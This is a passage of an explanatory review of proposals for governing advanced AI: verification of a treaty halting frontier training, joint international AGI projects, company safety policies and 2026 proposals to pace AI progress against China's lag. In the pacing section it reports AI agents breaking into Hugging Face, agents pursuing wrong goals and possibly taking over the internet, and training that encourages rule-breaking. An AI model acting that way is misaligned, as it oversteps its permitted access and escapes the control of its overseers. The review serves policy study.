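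Operators could also log every job, and inspectors could rerun a random sample of the jobs on other machines to see whether the results match. If the log accounts for nearly all of the chips' working hours, too few hours remain for a large secret training run. The inspectors would need a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak the code and data.

| Method | What it would check | How ready it is |
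|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Declared chips stay in place | Ready, if governments grant access |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Chips cannot join a large training run | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
| Repeating a sample of jobs | The operator's log is honest | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Tamper-resistant devices on or beside the chips | Location and type of work, without revealing data | Years of development |
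| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Secret projects | Ready |
| AI that reviews a company's code | Forbidden research at known companies | Similar tools exist, but are hard to secure against cheating |
| Proof of which data trained a model | Forbidden improvements in data | Needs more research |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* found in 2024 that most verification methods needed years of work. The exception was a tamper-resistant device that engineers could probably design and test in under two years and then fit to existing chips. For chips secure enough to monitor remotely, Scher and colleagues use an estimate of two to five years. That estimate was more than a year old when they wrote in late 2025, and they knew of no significant progress.

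The treaty could take effect before this technology is ready. If inspectors could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and anyone can check that a machine has no power. But taking effect that early might shut down much of the AI that people already use, and governments would be under great pressure to accept weaker checks instead.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that human inspectors could substitute for most of the missing technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies, with access to messages, code and records of computer use. Many companies already record much of what their employees do on screen, so inspectors could read the existing logs. They would catch most violations at known companies, but detecting hidden projects would still depend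 on finding their chips.

One objection to inspection is that inspectors would learn secrets. Scher and colleagues would let them examine code and data on site or through secure channels approved by the technical body, but would log every access and forbid them to remove data or storage devices. AI Frontiers argues that rival governments can steal AI companies' secrets anyway, so inspection would add less risk than it seems. That is plausible for companies whose staff change jobs often, but less so for a military data centre. The draft allows lighter inspection at sensitive sites, which would make them the best places to cheat, so the trade-off between transparency and security remains unsolved there.

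### Watching researchers

Research leaves fewer traces than a data centre, and in his 2025 talk Scher called verifying it one of the plan's weak points. His 2026 paper lists 28 methods that might help. The number of people to watch is fairly small, though. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical, and about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

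Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary spying to work best against secret projects. A defector exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, for example. He suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Informants could also get asylum for their families. Known AI companies could have resident inspectors, as American nuclear power plants have had since 1978.

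Secret data centres are the hardest problem, because researchers can test many ideas on only a few chips. A secret team would still want a large cluster to make full use of its discoveries, so inspectors would read the code of every approved training run and look for unpublished methods. This would prevent the team from using its discoveries on monitored chips, but it could not stop a government that had also hidden a large cluster.

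The same measures could easily become oppressive. Governments might put monitoring software on researchers' computers, follow their later careers and make them work in secure buildings without their phones. Scher warns that bad governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues reply that states already control nuclear research, that drafters can keep the rules narrow, and that superintelligence in a few private hands would be a greater threat to freedom. The comparison of dangers is reasonable, but it would not help a researcher in a country without independent courts. The draft also lets a researcher's own government oversee interviews to prevent mistreatment by foreign inspectors, but few people would report a secret state project in front of an official of that state.

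A forbidden project now needs skilled people as well as chips, and any of those people could reveal it. Once AI can do the research by itself, the project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. Inspectors could monitor AI systems more closely than people without violating anyone's rights, but only on the chips they knew about.

### Enforcement and the risk of war

A member that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation, and the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the demand and five days to answer it. If the council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. They would need credible evidence but not the council's permission. The council would review the action afterwards.

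The deadlines are short because breakout could be quick. A state that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about twelve days and 10²⁷ in under four months. Scher and colleagues admit that leaving the chips intact may make breakout too quick. If the world destroyed its AI chips and the factories that make them, a state that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the AI services that the treaty is supposed to preserve.

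Leaving the treaty would require twelve months' notice, compared with three for the NPT. The departing state would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment, and other members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues know that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT. They suggest stronger measures the two powers could add, such as switches that would let each permanently disable the other's chips, though it is hard to imagine either government agreeing to that.

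The drafters respond to the objection that all this could start a war by arguing that states would attack a project they thought might kill everyone whether or not a treaty mentioned it, and that clear rules would make a miscalculation less likely. The draft forbids conquest and regime change, requires the attacker to say publicly what would make it stop, and instructs members not to retaliate. Abecassis, one of the drafters, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition of former rivals against a shared threat.

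That description suits a case in which the United States and China act together against a smaller country. It gives little indication of what would happen if one of them cheated, since an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start the kind of war that the treaty's clauses are meant to avoid. The ban on retaliation also would not bind a country that had never joined. Scher and colleagues cite the strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, but those strikes also ended the inspections that had shown where Iran's enriched uranium was. AI would make that problem worse, because a state could copy a finished model to another site before an attack.

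### Other supporters of a ban

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Miotti (2026) writes in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that the political figures who called for a ban include Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. He also counts more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who have warned about the danger and called for binding limits.

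Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban. He wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home first and then build an agreement with other countries. Members would respond to violations with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. He does not mention military force. Like MIRI, he relies on the narrow supply of chips and the visibility of large data centres.

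| | MIRI's draft (November 2025) | The earlier MIRI draft | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and related research | Much the same | Development of superintelligence |
| Who decides | The United States and China, each with a veto | A 15-seat council, by majority | Left open |
| First step | Joint US-China declarations | A treaty creating an agency | An American ban |
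| Strongest penalty | Military action | Military action | Sanctions and export controls |

Miotti's proposal requires less of governments, which makes it easier to support, but it leaves open which training runs to prohibit, which MIRI's thresholds are meant to settle. Nobody knows in advance which run will produce superintelligence, so a law that banned only superintelligence would still need to set an earlier limit. Companies would dispute any limit that stopped their next model.

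He also takes encouragement from nuclear non-proliferation, which people once thought hopeless, and notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation is a large part of the reason, but it deters states from using weapons they already have, while a ban on superintelligence has to stop them from building it in the first place.

### Political will and the cost of delay

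MIRI responded in 2026 to the objection that governments lack the political will for such a treaty. It said that many policies lack political will until that suddenly changes, perhaps after a crisis or a shift in public opinion. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that no government would want to build superintelligence if it understood that doing so would be suicide.

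The second reply works only for governments that accept MIRI's very pessimistic view. The reply concedes that a state might gamble if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. But Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to make governments stop. It should be, but in the race model described earlier, when the risk of catastrophe was modest, each country was better off racing whatever the other did. Even a government that wanted to stop would have to believe that its rival wanted to stop too.

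The comparison with North Korea does not help the case for a treaty much. According to the same page, North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because even its leaders do not want to die. But an AI treaty would have to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and North Korea built its weapons despite opposition from nearly everyone.

Because governments are not ready for the full treaty, Scher and colleagues describe how they might approach it in stages:

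1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other vital systems. They begin to track chips and research ways to verify an agreement.
2. They set up secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems every year and warn each other before large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test the methods of verification on each other.
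4. The treaty takes effect and other countries join.
5. Researchers use the halt to work on safety, while governments deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.
6. The world builds superintelligence, once it can do so safely.

The early steps would be useful even if the later ones never happened, though *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that technical cooperation between rivals carries its own risks. The staged approach is weak because it leaves AI development unrestricted for the first three stages. START I, one of the draft's main models, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If algorithms improved threefold a year for nine years, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 5 × 10¹⁹, which a single H100 could do overnight. A long negotiation would also give governments time to hide chips before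 inspections began.

The drafters make most of these points themselves. They write that the treaty would probably work if governments adopted it soon, but that delay could reduce its chances. Chips will spread to more places, and new methods may need less compute for training. Miotti likewise thinks monitoring could become impossible within a few years.

The draft's most serious concession is to let companies keep running existing models, because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That judgment is harder to defend now that AI does part of the research at the leading companies. If existing models can do such research, inspectors would have to check what people use models for, as well as what models they train, on every large group of chips in the world. Scher and colleagues warn that this might be impossible. The training limits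 are also out of date. If the threefold trend held for the year after the draft appeared, a ban as strict as the original would now have to start at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

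## A single international project to build advanced AI

MIRI's treaty would stop everyone from building more capable general AI. Other proposals would let a single developer controlled by several governments continue that work, replacing the companies that now compete. Such a project could also follow a halt. Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored project as one possible condition for ending theirs.

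A project is joint if several governments pay for it and control it. It is a monopoly if nobody else may build AI as advanced. A joint project that is not a monopoly is still a competitor, so only a monopoly ends the race. Suppose five developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, which makes the total risk 23 per cent. If governments created a sixth, equally careful developer, the total would rise to 26 per cent. If they merged two of the original five instead, it would fall to 19 per cent. It would fall to 5 per cent only if the project replaced all five. The lack of rivals could lower that risk further by removing the pressure to hurry, or raise it because no rival would expose the project's mistakes.

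Governments would need the same ban and inspections to keep a monopoly as to enforce a halt. The ban would be harder to keep in one respect, because a halt restricts research, while a monopoly project would go on making discoveries that could leak. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, concede that their project might learn to get the same ability from smaller models, and that outsiders could then apply the method to large ones. But governments would have more reason to comply with a monopoly than with a halt, because members would share in what the project produced.

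### Three designs

MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to build advanced AI. Its members would ban all other training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit MIRI later chose, and cut off chip exports to countries that refused. Researchers would work at an isolated site in a neutral country such as Singapore. They would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and enlarge them only after proving them safe. Any country could join the ban and share the benefits, but few people would see the research.

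Hausenloy and his co-authors say that they do not discuss whether any of this is politically feasible. They also propose no voting rule, so it is unclear who would decide whether a model was safe enough to enlarge.

"CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a looser label. In the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024), it means a monopoly in which one facility would do all frontier training and a separate agency would inspect everyone else. In Europe it usually means a way to catch up. EMBL's *A European Strategy for AI in Science* (2025) connects the label with a European Commission plan for AI in research, and Koukoulopoulos's *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (2026) uses it in arguing that scientists need an institutional response to recent AI mathematics.

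The most detailed European plan is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), which proposes spending €30–35 billion over three years on trustworthy general-purpose AI. The project isn't meant to end the AI race, and it would struggle to lead it, since Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025.

The third model is Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argued for this model in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), but left the details open. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) fills them in and includes a draft treaty.

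| | MAGIC | European "CERN for AI" | "Intelsat for AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Open to all, perhaps led by the United States and China | EU and associated states, the UK, Switzerland and Canada | Nine founders: the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Others may buy in |
| Votes | Not stated | Partly weighted by investment | Weighted by investment; 52% for the United States |
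| Model weights | Kept at one secure site | Some open, some licensed to trusted companies, the most sensitive for full members only | Encrypted and divided among the founders |
| Outsiders | No advanced training, no AI chips | Free to compete; may join less sensitive work | Cheap access and a share of profits if they stay below 10²⁷ FLOP; otherwise no AI trade |
| Monopoly? | Yes | No | Yes, if the limit holds |

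### Who would control the Intelsat version

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numerical settings that training produces, can run it, so they matter as much as the votes.

The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, so it could take most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would have 15 per cent of the votes between them, just enough to reach two-thirds when added to the United States' share.

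That check could fail because companies may buy some of the remaining shares, and their shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent on offer, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 votes left, or 67.5 per cent, and would need no other member's support. The founders' separate agreement would then be the only constraint, and the draft treaty leaves it out. This is probably an oversight in what Forethought calls work in progress, but it would have to be fixed. Enforcement also counts as a major decision, so the United States, the member most able to take over the project, could block any action against itself, and the project would be supranational only for the other members.

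The encryption is meant to prevent a takeover by requiring six of the nine founders to agree before anybody could unlock the weights. One standard method hides the key in a curve that takes any six points to reconstruct, and gives each founder one point. But a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so a government that seized a working data centre might get a usable copy, and half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. Forethought would therefore give the leaders of all the founding states access to switches that shut down the data centres, though these would help only if the leaders used them before somebody copied the weights.

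### What CERN, Intelsat and ITER did

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, is another common model because its members include the United States, Russia and China.

| | CERN | Intelsat | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposed | 1949 | 1961 | 1985 |
| First operation | 1957 (accelerator) | 1965 (satellite); worldwide in 1969 | Planned for 2034 |
| Who paid | Twelve European founders, roughly by national income | Members, by investment and charges for use | The EU about 45%, six others about 9% each |
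| Who controlled it | One vote per state | The United States, with 60.1% of the votes at first | A council of the seven members |
| Military advantage a leading power gave up | None | None | None |

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) considers CERN and ITER poor precedents for frontier AI, which has much greater military value. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. ITER also needed little secrecy, since governments had declassified most research on its type of fusion in 1958.

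Hausenloy and colleagues point out that CERN and ITER have machines nobody else has. Cost, rather than any treaty, stops other countries from building them, but several AI companies can already afford frontier training.

Intelsat is a better match because satellites were valuable both commercially and strategically. It was also set up quickly. The United States announced the plan in May 1961, signed an agreement with its allies in August 1964 and launched the first satellite eight months later. According to MacAskill and Hadshar, the project saved time by leaving out the UN and developing countries and by signing interim terms with a promise to renegotiate them. The final terms, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent.

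So the United States did give up control of something important, but its armed forces kept their own classified satellites, and American export rules limited what Intelsat could learn from them. Belfield prefers to compare an AI project with the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who shared the cost. The F-35 is closer to an AI project in military value and expense, but Washington refused to give its partners the full source code. In both cases the United States shared a service or a product and kept the most sensitive technology. The Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 would have required it to give up more, and was never created.

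Renegotiation may also work less well for AI. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States traded later influence for early control. Forethought's treaty would replace its interim terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. By then the country with the most control over AGI might have no reason to bargain. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise that the United States would be less willing to give up later influence if its dominance were growing.

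### Concentrated power and theft

A monopoly on AGI could become more powerful than the governments that own it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the project could become more powerful than any single signatory, and adds that it would need perhaps unprecedented coordination. Forethought replies that a project run by the United States alone would put fewer limits on one country's power. It expects a coalition of democracies to be harder to turn into a dictatorship than a single democracy, because each member would fear the others and demand safeguards. This is a good argument for choosing a joint project over a purely American one, but not over well-regulated private companies. Forethought accepts that an international project would be more centralised than those companies, and lists concentration of power among its own main doubts.

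A single project would also be the world's most valuable target for spies. Hausenloy and his co-authors would isolate its computers, divide researchers into groups that know little of each other's work, and monitor researchers' lives outside work. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people, as evidence that large secrets can be kept, but Soviet spies infiltrated it and helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb.

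When Belfield wrote, no AI company met the standard that RAND, an American research institute, sets for stopping criminal gangs and disloyal employees. He expects an allied project to be safer from theft than a company but less safe than a national project, because more governments would have access. Hausenloy and his colleagues also consider spreading the work over several laboratories, which would bring in more ideas about safety but give thieves more targets.

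### Would companies and governments join?

The leading companies would have to give up their independence, and probably their hopes of winning the race to build advanced AI. Intelsat is a partial precedent. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, planned its own satellite network, and Congress created a new company instead. But the government owned all the rockets, so AT&T could not have launched anything without it. AI companies own or rent their data centres, so they do not depend on the government in this way.

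Forethought proposes winning over some AI companies by contracting the work out to one or more of them and paying for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise manage. Companies that did not get the contract would still have strong reason to oppose the plan. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* recommends avoiding this conflict by letting people around the world buy shares in AI companies, under stronger government rules. Supporters of this approach consider it more practical than the CERN or Intelsat models if AGI is near. However, it would not end the race unless it left only one company.

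The United States would have reason to join because it could share costs, draw on foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making machines, but Belfield questions how far they would go, since the East Asian allies depend on American protection against China. Forethought answers that the threats need not be very credible because the United States would concede so little. Such small concessions make agreement easier, but they also mean the project would do little to restrain the United States.

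Much depends on whether American leaders expect AI to start improving itself very rapidly. They would give up more for an international project if they did, but Forethought thinks they are more likely to see AI as a technology on the scale of electricity. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, attributes the lack of support mainly to the absence of a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and states. The 2026 treaty is a step towards such a plan, but it cannot make joining in their interest, and as a plan becomes more detailed, each party can also see more clearly what it would lose.

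### The countries left out

Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the United States and China sponsoring MAGIC together. Belfield considers a joint Chinese-American project neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because frontier AI matters so much to national security, but also because of the risk of espionage. Forethought's plan would let China join, but not as a founder. It would also leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership easier.

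China seems to have little reason to accept. It would have to stop its own frontier training and buy a minority share in a project with an American majority. The Soviet Union had a similar objection to an international atomic authority, which it expected to be American in practice. Refusing would mean exclusion from AI trade, but American export controls already impose part of that penalty. Countries outside the project would also have to show "verifiably" that they had stayed below the limit, but the draft treaty creates no inspectorate to check.

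If China stayed out, the project would turn a race between companies into one between blocs. Forethought admits that the project's larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, but accepts this in exchange for a bigger lead, which the project could use to proceed more cautiously. If algorithms improve threefold a year and both sides have the same ones, a project with three times its rival's training compute is one year ahead, and a project with ten times as much is about two years ahead. Forethought thinks even a pause of a few months at the right moment could be very valuable. But if part of the lead came from better algorithms, that part would disappear at once if a spy stole them.

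A bigger lead also gives the excluded side more to fear. Forethought suggests that some countries might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war if the United States tried to build AGI alone. China would have much the same reasons to threaten a project run by the United States and eight of its allies. Belfield's plan includes agreements with adversaries, but only in the fifth and last phase, after the allies have built their project and merged the remaining Western projects into it.

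## Company safety commitments and proposals to slow the frontier

Members of an international project would have to agree on voting, funding and how to handle secrets before the project trained any models. Companies can act sooner by adopting rules for their own models, and a government can restrain the companies on its own territory, apparently without a treaty in either case. However, the leading companies' rules include exceptions that apply when competitors are less careful, and how long the United States could slow down without losing its lead depends on how far behind the Chinese companies are.

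### What companies promise if a rival is less careful

Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. It listed dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready in time. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic could loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments.

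Anthropic soon made that exception much wider. In version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, it wrote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because its own models would add little to the total risk. In that case, it promised to admit the danger publicly and press the US government for regulation. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

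Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective 8 July) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of others from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not commit to following alone. It also makes some promises that depend on what its competitors do. The first three rows below are Anthropic's, and the fourth is the case they do not cover.

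| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
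| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No specific commitment |

Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but does not promise to. The second commitment requires strong evidence about all of Anthropic's competitors, so one careless company is enough to cancel it. Those competitors could include Chinese companies, whose safeguards are especially hard for Anthropic to check. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Inspectors with access to every developer could supply that information, so a voluntary policy needs some of the same verification as a treaty.

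The definition of "highly capable" also delays the first two commitments. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI's contribution to research has doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic gives an example in which companies normally gain a factor of 3 a year from more compute and another 3 from better algorithms, or 9 in total. Doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, a factor of 81. By then AI would be improving so fast that there would be little time left to find out what competitors were doing.

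OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, ruled out releasing a model whose remaining risk was above "medium" and made no exception for what competitors did. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if it confirmed that the risks had really changed, said publicly that it was making an adjustment, judged that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

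The AI laboratory Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and described it as exploratory. In the second version, published in February 2025, it warned that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same.

Each of these clauses is reasonable on its own. If a competitor has already released a model that helps people make weapons, another company's refusal to release one protects nobody. But each company's conduct now depends partly on what the others do, so one careless developer could lead several companies to loosen their policies in turn. OpenAI's condition would slow this decline, but it only requires OpenAI's safeguards to stay more protective than those of the developer that started it. None of the three companies has promised to keep holding back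 if a close rival does not.

### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their proposal included other countries from the start, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

Anthropic's chief executive made a more detailed proposal in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to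 12 months, a more capable group of agents, equally prone to pursue the wrong goals, could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators much the same access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
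3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and verifiable.

Amodei puts global coordination last, as Aschenbrenner did with the international regime in his plan, but does not insist on that order. He also admits that some steps may be much harder than others.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for American legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency could extend the wait. According to *AI*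 (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait and has put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, notes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the November essay contains little about other countries, and infers that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown would probably be enough. Lifland disagrees. He expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a deal with China. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

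The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) says they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the three words that actually come next in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

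On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects a limit based on perplexity to push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it much more capable without making it better at predicting text. More reinforcement learning could also encourage rule-breaking like the Hugging Face break-in.

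One advantage of perplexity for an international agreement is that anyone who downloads a model can measure its perplexity on a chosen text. Outsiders could therefore check many of the best Chinese models by themselves, though they would need the makers' help to check most of the leading American ones. They could not check a model that its maker keeps secret. A limit that only American laboratories accepted would also give Chinese laboratories a fixed target to beat.

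### How far ahead the United States is

Each of these proposals would reduce the United States' lead unless China slowed down too. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind.

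In July a new Chinese model, Kimi K3, seemed to close the gap with American models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the best of them in front-end coding on Arena, a site that ranks AI models. A week after its release, the British and American testing centres published less impressive results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. In 41 tests of turning known browser flaws into attacks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in about 20. These preliminary tests covered only one dangerous skill, but cyberattack is more relevant to national security than web design is.

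Figures published since then are mixed. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap between US and Chinese models at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. That is hard to convert into time, because the last few points on a test can take many months to gain. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on copying.

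A separate comparison by Epoch AI suggests a smaller gap. Since January 2026, the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. CAISI (2026) judged that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable downloadable model when it came out. If Chinese models held that position for most of the year, China was about four months behind on Epoch AI's index.

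Seven months is a reasonable central estimate, with a plausible range of four to nine. All these figures compare released models. Either country could have stronger unreleased models, and American companies are known to have some.

### What a wait costs

In the simplest case, each wait delays the leader by its full length while the rival continues at its old speed. A six-month lead, or about 180 days, then lasts for three generations of models if each wait is 60 days, and for two if each is 90 days.

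| American lead | Generations with a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8.6 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 12.9 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 months | 15 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 9 months | 19.3 | 4.5 | 3 |

Assuming a seven-month lead instead of a six-month one makes little difference, since the United States could still take only two or three full 90-day waits. The uncertainty about the lead matters more. If the lead is four months, the second wait would put China ahead, but if it is nine months, China would not pull ahead until the fourth.

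If the leader starts with a lead of L, each wait delays it by d, and the rival loses time r per generation, then the lead after n generations is L − n(d − r). An agreement with China would make the rival wait as long as the leader, so r would equal d and the lead would not shrink. The American proposals depend on either d being smaller than it looks or r being above zero without an agreement, and there is some evidence for both.

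A wait probably delays progress by less than its full length, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Lifland models waits of 60 to 90 days that begin in January 2027 and apply to every improvement in a model. He estimates that they would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A seven-month lead over China would then shrink to five months at the first milestone and to between 2 and 3.5 months at the second. If the lead were only four months, China might reach the second milestone first. Lifland stresses that these are medians of very wide ranges. He also estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, and that its six-week postponement of training would delay them by two or three days.

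In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By Lifland's estimates, the waits he now proposes would provide less than half a year, unless the agency lengthened them substantially. A slowdown of a year or two would also be longer than any recent estimate of the American lead, so it seems to require either restraint by China or some other American advantage that lasts longer.

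Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has an advantage over China because it has about nine times as much AI computing power. A leading American company has roughly 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates might make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. At that rate, the American company would gain 0.9 days on its rival for every day it worked at full speed, and could make up for a 90-day delay in 100 days. Even if its models were no better than China's, the United States could run about nine times as many of them in factories, offices and the armed forces.

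Parrack also doubts that going slowly is as big a disadvantage as it seems. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have prevented some of these delays. Companies could also use a slowdown to protect their models from spies.

These are good reasons not to treat seven months as a fixed budget. But the estimate of 1.9 is hard to reconcile with the record so far. If American companies were that much faster, the gap should have been growing, but most recent estimates are close to or below Epoch AI's average since 2023. Parrack can answer that computing power will matter more as AI does more of the research. Chinese companies may also have kept up by learning from American models.

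In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese progress into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. They argue that we should estimate the gap that would exist if the United States slowed down. If a third of Chinese progress came from American models and slowed in step with them, delaying each American generation by 90 days would delay China by 30 days. A seven-month lead would then last 3.5 generations instead of 2.3, or 4.7 if the share were half. Nobody knows the true share, though tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation could be important and relatively easy to reduce.

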